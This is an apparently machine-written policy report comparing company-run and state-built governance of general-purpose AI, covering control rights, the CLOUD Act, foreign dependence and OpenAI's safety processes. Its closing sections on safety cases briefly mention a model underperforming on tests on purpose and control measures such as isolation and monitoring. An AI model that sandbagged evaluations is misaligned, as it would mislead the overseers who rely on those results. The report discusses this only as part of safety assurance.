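# Private and State-Built Governance of General-Purpose AI: Safety, Cost and Speed Compared

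## The two arrangements and the layers of an AI system

General-purpose AI means a model that can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, writing a program or translating a court ruling, and on which other people build products. Anyone who wants to offer such a model also needs electricity, chips, data centers, training data and some way of limiting misuse. Whoever controls these has a large say in what the system may do, who may use it and who can switch it off.

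At one end of the range of arrangements, a single company does nearly everything, from training the model to running it and policing its use. At the other end, a state builds or adapts its own system and governs it under its own law. Policy writers usually call the state's version "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a state controls to a degree it chooses.

### The layers

The AI stack is the set of parts that an AI service needs. It is commonly pictured as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for questions of governance, data and safeguards should be counted as separate layers, making seven in total.

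Energy is the bottom layer. Data centres need power day and night to run and cool their chips, and nearby utilities usually supply it. The chips do the arithmetic. US firms design most of the advanced ones, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them (Singh and Sengupta, 2025, *Sovereign AI*). One designer, Nvidia, supplies the processors for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects maintained by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. China is the main exception, with chips from Huawei and Baidu.

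Data centres house the chips and connect them. Some developers run their own, but many rent from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle or Alibaba. This layer is very concentrated. By CSET's figures, the United States controls 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 percent.

Data is the text, code and images a model learns from, plus any records it retrieves when in use. Developers gather much of it from the web. Governments hold data that developers cannot collect this way, such as health and tax records. The model is the product of training. The best-known suppliers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China, and Mistral in France.

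Safeguards limit harmful use or behaviour: refusals trained into the model, classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers) and monitoring of accounts. The developer normally supplies them when it runs the model itself. When someone else runs the model, they are responsible for the classifiers and monitoring, which may not exist. Applications are the products people use directly. Thousands of organisations supply them, from start-ups to tax offices.

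### Training, weights and access

CNAS records how South Korea's A.X K1 was trained. A consortium led by the telephone company SK Telecom, with government grants, collected about 10 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages, code, books and Korean documents. It then trained the model on them for about 73 days, using 1,024 Nvidia processors at first and 1,536 later. During such a run, the computers gradually adjust a very large set of numbers until the model predicts the text well. A further stage of training then shapes how the model answers.

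Those numbers are called weights. A.X K1 has 519 billion of them, and for most purposes they are the model. Running the model means using the weights to compute an answer to a user's request. Each answer costs almost nothing compared with training, but the running costs continue for as long as anyone uses the system. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without asking its developer.

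A developer can offer hosted access to a model or release it as an open-weight model. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer sees the traffic and can refuse a request, change the model quickly, or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and others can run and change them.

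The Chinese company Moonshot went through both stages within weeks. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It still planned to release the weights by July 27 so that other organisations could host the model on their own machines. In the autumn, it repeated the sequence with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about 3 trillion weights. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company offered the hosted version first and promised the weights for November 4.

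A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities. The methods that let users adapt an open-weight model to their needs also let them remove its guardrails.

An open-weight release also includes less than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A government with only the weights can run the model and retrain parts of it, but it cannot check what the model learned from. The public consortium behind Switzerland's national model did publish its weights, data and training code.

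### The two arrangements defined

In a **single-company stack**, one company trains the model, runs it on servers it owns or rents, sets its safety rules and monitors its use. The company does not have to own every layer. Anthropic's hosted service for its Claude models fits the definition because Anthropic does all four jobs, even though it buys chips from suppliers and rents data centres.

**State-built localised governance** means that a state builds, funds or adapts a model and its infrastructure and governs them under its own law. Many projects described as "sovereign" meet only part of this definition.

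One reason is that governing a system differs from owning it. Governing means setting and enforcing rules. The European Union does this through its AI Act and China through its registration regime for algorithms, and both cover models owned by private companies. A state can also own a system without building it. The emirate of Abu Dhabi owns a sovereign AI cloud meant to keep government data within its borders, but the American company Oracle operates it, on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips.

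A system is localised when it fits local law, language and institutions, whether or not a state built it. A foreign company can adapt a system in this way if it has reason to, and a state can build a model that fits its own country badly. Singh and Sengupta ask whether a domestically built model still counts as sovereign if its training data reflects the norms and politics of other countries. They also point out that a law requiring data to be kept on domestic servers (data localisation) does not stop a foreign firm from accessing and managing that data. In their usage, data sovereignty also requires control of the technology that stores and processes the data.

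### Between the pure types

Most real arrangements combine private and state-built elements. The simplest for a government is to subscribe to a foreign hosted model. The government immediately gets access to the strongest systems on the market, but it can influence them only through contracts and regulation.

It can also bring a foreign model into a local data centre. The Chinese company Zhipu offers Chinese large language models (LLMs) on hardware at the customer's site, which it sells as "sovereign LLM infrastructure". CSET names Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya as countries that can host AI this way. The data stays on site, but the model and the expertise to maintain it come from China.

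A third route is to fine-tune an open-weight model, or train it further, on local text. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), most of the government-backed model projects that disclose a starting point have taken this route, and Meta's Llama appears in 14 of the 25. The state can keep using the model because the foreign developer cannot withdraw what it has published, but the state has no claim on the next version.

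Finally, a state can have a model trained domestically from scratch. CNAS counts 21 such projects, more than double the number at the end of 2024. About two-thirds of the models have fewer than 70 billion weights, against 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and CNAS judges that all of them lag far behind the best models. A weaker model under domestic control can still be good enough for some jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, fine-tuned Apertus, the Swiss national model, to translate confidential documents, and it translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout. This is only limited evidence, because the test was narrow and Llama Scout was nowhere near the frontier.

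Even this last route leaves some foreign dependence. A.X K1 is as home-grown as such models get, but it was trained on Nvidia chips. CNAS observes that a national data centre built to avoid American cloud companies only moves the exposure to another layer of the American stack. A country's place on the range can also change. Singh and Sengupta warn that updates, user feedback and links to outside services can bring foreign dependence back into a model that started without it.

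### Why governments want their own

CSET sorts the motives into three groups. *National interest* covers security and prosperity, including the protection of domestic industry. *Technological sovereignty* is the wish to control sensitive data and critical infrastructure and to avoid relying on foreign technology. *Soft power* is influence abroad through standards and culture. CSET assigns national interest to the United States and China, technological sovereignty to France, soft power to Singapore, and all three to India. Soft power fits Singapore only loosely, since the national strategy that CSET quotes is mostly about connecting to global networks and pooling resources with like-minded countries.

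CNAS divides the same subject into security, economy, culture and autonomy. Culture deserves its own category because a government that wants a model to handle its own languages well has a different problem from one that fears a foreign supplier will cut it off. Fine-tuning may solve the first problem while doing little about the second. Governments tend to use broad terms. According to the OECD's summary, trust, opportunity and sovereignty guide Canada's national strategy of June 2026.

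Vendors also have an interest in AI sovereignty. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a main driver and beneficiary of the term. A country that decides to own its computing power will very likely buy Nvidia's chips. This doesn't make the governments' reasons bad, but it is a reason to ask who produced the figures behind them.

Singh and Sengupta, who both work for the consultancy Accenture, turn the aims into a planning model. Sovereignty rests on four pillars: data (D), compute (C), model autonomy (M) and normative alignment (N), the last meaning that a system reflects local languages, values and priorities. A government divides a fixed budget among them. Each pillar has a score between 0 and 1, and for D, C and N the score is 1 − e^(−ax), where x is the money spent and a is how well the country turns money into capacity.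 Early spending therefore buys a lot and later spending less and less. Model autonomy gets a bonus when data and compute are both strong:

M = min{1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC}

Suppose θ is 0.4. With data and compute both at 0.5, the bonus is 0.1. If data drops to 0.1, the bonus shrinks to 0.02, and much of the computers' value is wasted. Overall sovereignty, S, is an average of the four scores, using weights the government chooses to match its priorities. The budget is best when the next dollar would raise S by the same amount in any pillar.

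The model treats openness to the rest of the world, O, as a separate choice. Openness brings benefits that level off, g ln(1 + kO), and a cost in exposure that rises steadily, pO. If α is the importance of sovereignty relative to openness and λ is the government's sensitivity to risk, the best level works out at

O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k

within the limits of 0 and 1. A more nervous government, with a higher λ, opens up less. Complete isolation is best only when the very first step of openness costs more than it brings.

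The model helps show why lopsided programmes disappoint, but it has a flaw on that point. Singh and Sengupta write that model control is hard to achieve if data or compute lags, yet their formula allows M to approach 1 on direct spending alone, with no data or compute. A larger limitation for comparing forms of governance is that S measures autonomy, so a country could reach a high S with a system that nobody had tested.

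### Safety, cost and speed

Comparing the arrangements therefore requires other measures. **Safety** here means how well someone can show that a system is safe. Safety assurance is evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, given to someone entitled to reject it. A safety case is a structured document that presents this evidence and argument. An arrangement does well if the evidence concerns the system people use, with its current safeguards and latest update, and if a refusal by the checker delays the release. A short list of known incidents proves little, because a system that no one monitors will also have a short list.

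**Cost** is the capital needed to get a working system plus the money to keep it working. Costs should be compared at a stated level of ability, since a small model is cheaper than a frontier model but can do less. An arrangement does well on cost if it reaches the ability the task requires for less money, and if its backer can keep paying for power, staff, new chips and retraining. Cost also depends on how many users share it. Subscribers to a hosted model split the cost of training with every other customer, while a state with its own model has far fewer people to split it with.

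**Speed** is response time, measured from the start of an incident to its containment. It includes the time taken to detect the problem, decide what to do and do it. A fast response is good only if it contains the incident. A provider that halts its own servers within the hour has contained little if copies of the weights are running elsewhere. Losing a system can also be a crisis, as users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found during its 18-day suspension in June 2026. The measures that matter then are continuity of access and how soon a fallback (a second system, prepared in advance) can take over. Containment and continuity conflict, because a provider with the power to stop a model everywhere can also cut off a hospital in another country.

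### The position in late 2026

American companies with hosted models lead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on December 3 by counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached each leading open-weight model's score. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337 and was 93 days behind an earlier Claude model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows until open-weight developers release a better model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out.

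Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's October 2026 figure is six to seven months, and AISI's is four to seven, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, found a lag of about eight months when it evaluated one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. Because the tests and models differ, a range is more useful than a single figure, and three to eight months behind the best *public* models is a fair summary. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka notes, and outsiders can't tell how much earlier.

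A state that adapts the best open-weight model thus starts from a model that is a few months old. CNAS counted one government-backed AI project in January 2023 and 184 by mid-2026, in 67 countries and the European Union. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) reports that over 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only "a handful" have backed it with dedicated money for sovereign computing. The counts differ mainly because CNAS includes model and data projects and programmes still in development. Even in the CNAS count, 40 percent of the countries back just one project, and ten countries account for roughly 90 percent of the disclosed investment.

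More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 percent since April 2026. This rise may reflect greater independence, less disclosure about suppliers, or both.

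## What counts as control: ownership, location, jurisdiction and the power to stop

A government that claims to control an AI system may mean that it owns the computers, that they are on its territory, that its courts can give orders to the operator, or that it can switch the system off. Any of these can be true without the others.

Splitting control into six rights makes it easier to see who holds each one. In the table below, the company runs a hosted model, and the state has its own copy of a model on servers in its own territory.

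| Right | Single-company stack | State-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the weights, training data and logs | The company. Outsiders see what it agrees to show, or what a law forces it to show | The state, except for the training data of a foreign base model |
| Change the model or its safeguards | The company, for all users at once | The state, for its own copy. A foreign developer decides what the next base model is like |
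| Decide who may use it | The company, within its home country's sanctions and export rules | The state, until it publishes the weights |
| Stop it | The company, everywhere, and any government that can give the company a binding order | The state, on its own servers only |
| Keep it running | The company, as long as governments and suppliers allow it. Customers have only a contract | The state, as long as its chips, software and staff hold out |
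| Answer for it in court | The company, within the limits its contracts set | The state or its agency, usually in its own courts |

As the fourth row shows, building a system does not by itself give the builder the power to stop it. A company that hosts its model can halt it for every user in the world, but a state that has published the weights of its national model, as Switzerland has, can shut it down only on its own machines. A government that mainly wants the power to stop a model may therefore gain more from jurisdiction over a company that hosts one than from building its own.

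Nobody has full control over whether a system keeps running. The company needs chips, power and its home government's permission, while the state needs spare parts and software updates, many of them from abroad. Having its own copy protects the state only against the supplier's refusal to serve it.

Answering in court is a duty, but it belongs in the list because people harmed by a system have no remedy unless someone bears that duty. State backing does not guarantee that anyone will. The documentation for SEA-LION, Singapore's national language model, disclaims all liability for damage from the published weights, so a hospital that built a service on them would probably have to answer for the results itself.

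### What companies sell as sovereignty

Many of the products governments buy as "sovereign" give them some of these rights and leave the rest with the seller. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, surveyed the main products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI for Stanford's HAI.

Nvidia comes closest to selling ownership. Its "AI factory" is a complete, predesigned data centre that can take as little as 90 days to deploy, and the study found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported such projects. The local partner is often a telephone company. OpenAI sells access instead, and by June 2026 it had 18 country programmes, about half of them tied to its Stargate data-centre project. It offers to adapt ChatGPT to local languages and keep data in the country, but the customer cannot inspect or modify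 the underlying model. A country can therefore have OpenAI's service running within its borders and still hold few of the rights in the table.

The three cloud companies sell several levels of sovereignty. At the lowest level, the American company owns and runs the cloud and adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud so that it cannot read their data. These controls do not remove American jurisdiction. Microsoft and AWS promise to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, and Meinhardt and colleagues treat this as an admission that the companies remain subject to such orders.

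A stronger version puts a local company in charge. In France, S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls, runs a cloud on Google's software, and Bleu, a venture of Orange and Capgemini, runs one on Microsoft's. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud falls between the two versions. Only EU residents operate it, but AWS owns it through German subsidiaries, so the study rates its legal protection as narrower.

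The strongest version is a disconnected or "air-gapped" cloud, which runs on the customer's premises under local staff, sometimes with no internet link. Defence and intelligence agencies are typical buyers. Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how complete the separation is in practice.

The survey finds that, overall, the products change the form of dependence more often than they end it. It covers flagship products and relies on public information, so it is good evidence of what is for sale but weak evidence of how a partner-run cloud would fare against an actual American order.

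### The CLOUD Act and the sovereign cloud

The order that European governments discuss most comes from the CLOUD Act of 2018. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), the Act was meant to give investigators of serious crime faster access to electronic evidence that US-based providers hold. Its central rule, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *18 U.S.C. § 2713*, requires a provider to preserve or disclose customers' data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether that data is inside or outside the United States.

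The rule depends on who controls the data, not where it is stored, but *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out that the Act never defines "possession, custody, or control". The omission hardly matters for an ordinary American cloud with a data centre in Paris, but it matters a great deal for a cloud like S3NS, whose defenders' case depends on Google supplying the software without controlling any of the data.

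The CLOUD Act is narrower than its reputation suggests. Inside Privacy's *Department of Justice Releases White Paper on CLOUD Act* explains that it applies to companies already under US jurisdiction, and that the department expects American courts to weigh the other country's interests when an order conflicts with foreign law. The Act governs the disclosure of data and gives nobody the power to switch off a service. That power comes from sanctions, export controls and the providers' own terms of use. Political debate tends to treat disclosure and loss of service as a single risk, but they need different remedies, since encryption helps only against disclosure.

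Providers have been fairly open under oath about disclosing data to governments. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, to guarantee that data from public bodies would never go to the US government without French consent. Heise's *Not sovereign* reports that he could not, but said it had never happened. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes a blunter statement from the same hearing: "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

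An inquiry by the lower house examined the same issue in May 2026. Its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked the companies whether they would be legally required to hand over French data once a judge had rejected their objections (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

- Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, did not give a yes or no, even when Chatelain repeated the question. De Bilbao testified that Microsoft contests such requests, had never disclosed data from a European public administration, and had one case involving a private company in the past three years.
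- Arnaud David of AWS called the question hypothetical. AWS had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States, and its systems prevent its own staff from reading customers' data.
- Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud answered that Google complies with judges, American ones included. In France alone it receives about 15,000 official requests a year and answers 80 percent.

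Chatelain took the missing answers as a yes. That is the natural reading, since a company that has lost its last appeal can only obey or break the law. But if the low numbers are right, disclosure of European government data has so far been a legal possibility rather than a practice. David had testified that the AWS figures include secret requests, while Google publishes only broad ranges for intelligence requests because American rules allow nothing more precise. The committee's chairman, Philippe Latombe, still doubted that anyone could count so exactly when some requests are secret.

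AI makes the technical defence harder. A customer can encrypt stored files and keep the key, but a model has to compute on readable text. Microsoft addresses this with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. The customer then has to trust the hardware, which is usually foreign as well.

Chatham House, a London policy institute, lists the US CLOUD Act among the growing reasons for sovereign AI. It cites a November 2025 white paper in which the Canadian government warned that another country's legal claims could put data stored in Canada at risk. China raises the same problem because it requires companies that store data within its jurisdiction to give the state access.

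### Foreign chips and the updates they need

A state can avoid foreign operators by running its own data centre. It then decides who can use the machines, shut them down and see the logs, but it is still vulnerable to problems with supply.

Dependence on foreign chips can cause problems before a facility opens. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Kazakhstan's first supercomputer was long delayed because US export controls held up its Nvidia chips. Switching suppliers is also hard, because moving from Nvidia to AMD or Intel requires rewriting a lot of code.

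Installed chips keep working whether or not the US government approves. But the software around them needs updates, including new drivers (the programs that let a computer use its chips) and, above all, security fixes. There is little public evidence on how long an AI data centre could run without these updates. The best substitute is the French testimony on cloud software, which is only a rough guide to chips.

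At S3NS, Google places each update on a quarantine server, and Thales alone decides whether and when to install it. Thales has publicly committed to keeping the service running for twelve months if the updates stop. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's chief technology officer, told the same hearing that unpatched systems do not stop overnight and that the risks would take a few half-years to become serious. Chatelain put to the companies the French cybersecurity agency's estimate that attackers take five days on average to exploit an unpatched flaw. Other professionals had told the inquiry that it takes 24 hours.

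These figures describe different things. A system without updates can keep answering requests for a year but be open to attackers within a week. Limantour argues that an attack usually needs a chain of ten or twenty steps, and the defender only has to block one. That is reasonable for a well-staffed operator, but a small ministry that has just lost its supplier is less likely to block even one, unless its system is cut off from the internet.

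Systems that look fully national can also be dependent in this way. Chatelain's *Synthèse rapport commission d'enquête numérique* reports, from what French administrations told the inquiry, that most still host their own data but rely on Microsoft for operating systems and office software, Oracle for databases and VMware for the software that divides one physical server into many virtual ones. The gendarmerie is the exception. It began switching to open-source software in the early 2000s, and fewer than 2 percent of its workstations now have Microsoft Office. A state can therefore end this kind of dependence, but the gendarmerie's switch took two decades and involved software that had free alternatives, which advanced chips do not.

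### A national model on a foreign base

SEA-LION shows what a state controls when it adapts someone else's weights. It is one of two national language models in a S$70 million programme. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, describes it as grounded in the region and not a frontier model.

AI Singapore, the national AI programme, trained the first small versions from scratch, then built later ones on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it added a version built on Alibaba's Qwen. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that the base model had been trained on 36 trillion tokens. Alibaba supplied technical support and another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, and AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the evaluation.

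The May 2026 version is even more of a mixture. Its documentation, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, gives Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B as the starting point, which was then trained to imitate a larger Alibaba model, a method called distillation. AI Singapore used an open-weight OpenAI model as the judge in its conversation test, and the published speeds were measured on Nvidia chips. Singapore's own contribution was the regional training material, the tests its linguists localised, and the money.

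By the six rights, Singapore has more control than the model's foreign parts suggest. It has its own copy and can change it, and neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can take it away. Singapore cannot inspect the 36 trillion tokens used to train the earlier version, and it cannot recall the weights it has published under a permissive licence. According to the same documentation, the model "has not been aligned for safety", which is a question of assurance.

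Singapore's main risk is losing access to future versions of the models it builds on. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, SEA-LION would keep working but slowly fall behind. AI Singapore reduces this risk by using several suppliers. Montalan (2026), a member of the team, notes that the May release also came in a version built on Gemma 4, and GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* counts four base families. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* includes one built on Apertus, the Swiss public model. The data and tests can be reused with a new base model, so they are the part Singapore controls most fully. This approach protects Singapore well if any one developer stops publishing weights, but poorly if all of them stop at once. The Apertus version has 8 billion weights, compared with 27 billion for the main Qwen version.

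### A company under orders

Sanctions are the clearest example of how a government can act through a company. The United States has sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court, including Nicolas Guillou of France. At the hearing in May 2026, Latombe asked Google whether Guillou could open a Gmail account, even for private use. Geraud de Lescazes confirmed that he could not. A decision in Washington had cut off a French citizen in Europe from an everyday service, wherever Google's servers were located.

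De Bilbao rated the chance of a general cut-off as extremely low or non-existent, arguing that Microsoft is investing so heavily in Europe that pulling the switch would be "suicidal", and that the company is not the US government. This is a good argument that Microsoft would not choose to leave, but a weaker one that it would keep providing service if ordered to stop. It is weaker still if the order is narrow, because cutting off one judge costs a provider almost no revenue, while cutting off a continent would cost it a large part of its business. Governments should therefore worry more about orders aimed at a person, an agency or a single model than about a general cut-off.

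AWS promises customers of its European cloud twelve months' notice before it ends any service there, and keeps a copy of the source code in Europe. Google promises customers access to its code if its services are interrupted, though Geraud de Lescazes conceded that customers would need engineers able to use it. Nobody has had to test these promises in a dispute between governments.

A supplier can also withdraw without being ordered to, as OpenAI did when it shelved its Stargate project in Britain. Meinhardt and colleagues call this a sharp blow to the country's sovereign AI plans.

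A state-built system's selling point is that it takes orders from only one government, but that is a drawback for people who have reason to fear that government. A foreign company may go to court against a demand to hand over a dissident's conversations, as Microsoft says it does with customers' data. If a ministry runs its own model, there is no company to refuse the demand. Chatham House warns that sovereign AI can give governments the tools to automate repression and surveillance.

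### Whether location matters

These cases support the general argument that a system located in one country can be controlled from another. Controlling a system means being able to decide what it does even when others object. The operator carries out decisions about a running system, and it obeys the governments that can punish it. For a multinational company, these include the government of its home country, wherever the servers are. Even a purely local operator depends on other countries for chips, updates and new models.

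The best-supported step in the argument is the one from the operator to its home government. The CLOUD Act writes this step into law for data, and the Gmail case shows it for access. It loses its force when the operator is local, which is why France took such care over S3NS, where Google has 5 percent of the shares and an observer's seat but no vote. The step about supplies is also true, but a supplier that withholds updates weakens a system over months rather than switching it off. The argument shows only that location is not enough for control, and leaves open what benefits location does have.

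Turobov (2025), in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, accepts that where control sits matters more than where the technology comes from. States that control their own data and infrastructure can do five things: audit systems, keep sensitive data under local law, switch suppliers, influence international standards, and combine domestic and foreign products. Britain's AISI tests frontier models, but inspectors can examine the hundreds of systems running in hospitals, welfare offices and councils only if the vendor agrees. Turobov argues that a government in that position has "rented access" on terms that others can revise.

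Turobov rightly argues that a government needs the weights, the training data and the logic of the decisions to check a welfare system for bias. But the argument settles on a remedy too quickly, because owning the data centre provides none of these if the model running there belongs to OpenAI. Ownership does give the government logs of what people asked and what the system answered, which are often the most useful evidence of bias. For the rest, the government needs an open model, a contract or a law. A law can also bind a company whose servers are abroad, provided the company wants to keep selling in the country.

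Location also gives a state the right to enforce court orders on site, which Turobov does not list. Its courts can send officers to a building in the country and imprison staff there who disobey. The state can therefore nearly always stop a system on its own soil, whoever owns it. To keep the system running, however, it needs the cooperation of suppliers abroad, whom it cannot arrest.

### The power to stop against continuity of access

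Suppose a developer finds a dangerous flaw in a model that a foreign health ministry depends on. If the developer can halt the ministry's copy without the ministry's consent, the ministry cannot rely on continued access. If the ministry can prevent this, the developer cannot contain the flaw. Only one of them can have final control over any single copy. The conflict remains even if both act in good faith, because the power to halt a copy over a safety flaw is also the power to halt it over a trade dispute.

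Each protection described above also makes it harder to stop or fix a harmful system. Geraud de Lescazes told the French inquiry that nobody can disconnect Google's air-gapped cloud because it is already disconnected. That is reassuring for a defence ministry worried about Washington, but it also means that Google cannot withdraw a faulty model from it. Thales alone decides when to install an urgent security fix, which keeps Google out of the system but also prevents it from fixing a vulnerability itself. AWS's twelve months' notice would give a hospital time to move, but a twelve-month delay is too long when a system is already doing harm. The whole attraction of SEA-LION is that Alibaba cannot withdraw the base model, but Alibaba still could not withdraw it if someone found that the weights gave useful help to attackers.

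Rules can reduce the conflict but not end it. A treaty or contract could require the developer and the host government to agree before anyone halts a system. That protects the host against a political cut-off, but it slows the response to a real danger and prevents any response if the host disagrees. The parties could also limit the reasons for a shutdown and let a court review it afterwards. This keeps the response fast, but the user can contest the shutdown only after losing the system.

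The other approach is to keep the task running rather than the model. A hospital with a backup system from a supplier under a different government can accept that someone else could stop its main one. Two American models would not be enough, since one order could stop both. Two national models built on the same base would also fail if the reason for stopping was a flaw in that base. During the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, users had to find out whether they had such a backup.

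## Safety assurance inside the company that builds the model

The power to stop a system helps only if someone knows when to use it. Safety assurance provides that knowledge through evidence, an argument, and a judge who can hold the model back. A company may have hundreds of test scores but no explanation of why they show that the product is safe, or it may have a careful argument that nobody has the authority to reject.

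In a single-company stack, the developer gathers the evidence, writes the safety argument and, for the most part, chooses who evaluates it. OpenAI is a good example because it has published its rules and a serious incident in July 2026 tested them.

### How OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy covering model abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches High, and during development as well if the model reaches Critical.

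The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its list of risks also includes harmful manipulation and loss of control. It counts a single incident as severe if a model materially contributes to it and it kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI (2026) describes the older policy as the foundation and the newer one as a public application of parts of it.

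The process starts with thresholds. The legal framework has three cyber tiers. A tier 1 model gives an attacker public information or help with known methods. A tier 2 model removes the bottlenecks that keep small groups from attacking on a large scale. A tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal. The biological tiers range from minor help, to real help for a novice making a known agent, to help for an expert making a new one. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It has no finished tiers for manipulation, which it expects to catch mainly by monitoring after release.

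Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests that stand in for the real danger, and it sets in advance the score at which a model may have crossed a threshold. A score below that level helps rule out a crossing. If a model scores higher, OpenAI gathers slower evidence, such as outside evaluations and red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the model misbehave, because a high score alone does not prove that the model has crossed the threshold. It treats any one measurement of ability as a minimum, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. OpenAI bases the final decision on what it calls a "holistic judgment" rather than on any single score.

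OpenAI then weighs the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is too high, it does not release the model until it has added more safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, it records why, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate those reasons. This is a good rule because it gives later reviewers something definite to check.

After release, classifiers, human reviewers and investigators look for misuse. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if their abilities have not materially changed or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

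Since the summer of 2026, the same kind of checking has started much earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by OpenAI's own staff) and external deployment. Research models run in closed environments. OpenAI tests a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, before staff can use it, and monitors it closely while they do. Protection against public misuse comes last. A model must pass a review to move from one stage to the next.

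The people who judge the safety of OpenAI's models are mostly insiders. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them and can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, as testifying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The public learned of these requests from testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

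Anthropic puts more weight on outside reviewers. It publishes Risk Reports and gives reviewers a fuller version. One reviewer is METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns the February 2026 report. For that review, METR had the five passages Anthropic had removed from the public text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. OpenAI promises less in its legal framework, under which it "may" seek the views of outside experts.

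The leading companies' safety policies are broadly similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. The difficulties OpenAI had with that commitment in 2026 could therefore arise at other companies.

### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that AI companies write them too, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

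*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful early guide to the content of safety cases, and it sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. The developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

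To support the claim that a model cannot seriously help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer has to show that the tests cover the difficult steps, that the testers drew out the model's best performance, and that its scores stayed below the threshold. The argument fails if the model does badly on the tests on purpose. OpenAI takes this possibility seriously enough that even its lowest loss-of-control tier describes a model that may subtly underperform when told to.

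Inability is the easiest of the four arguments to check, but it stops holding as models improve. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its new model, Astra, might have Critical cyber abilities. After that, OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was safe because it lacked hacking skill, and had to rely on controls such as isolation and monitoring.

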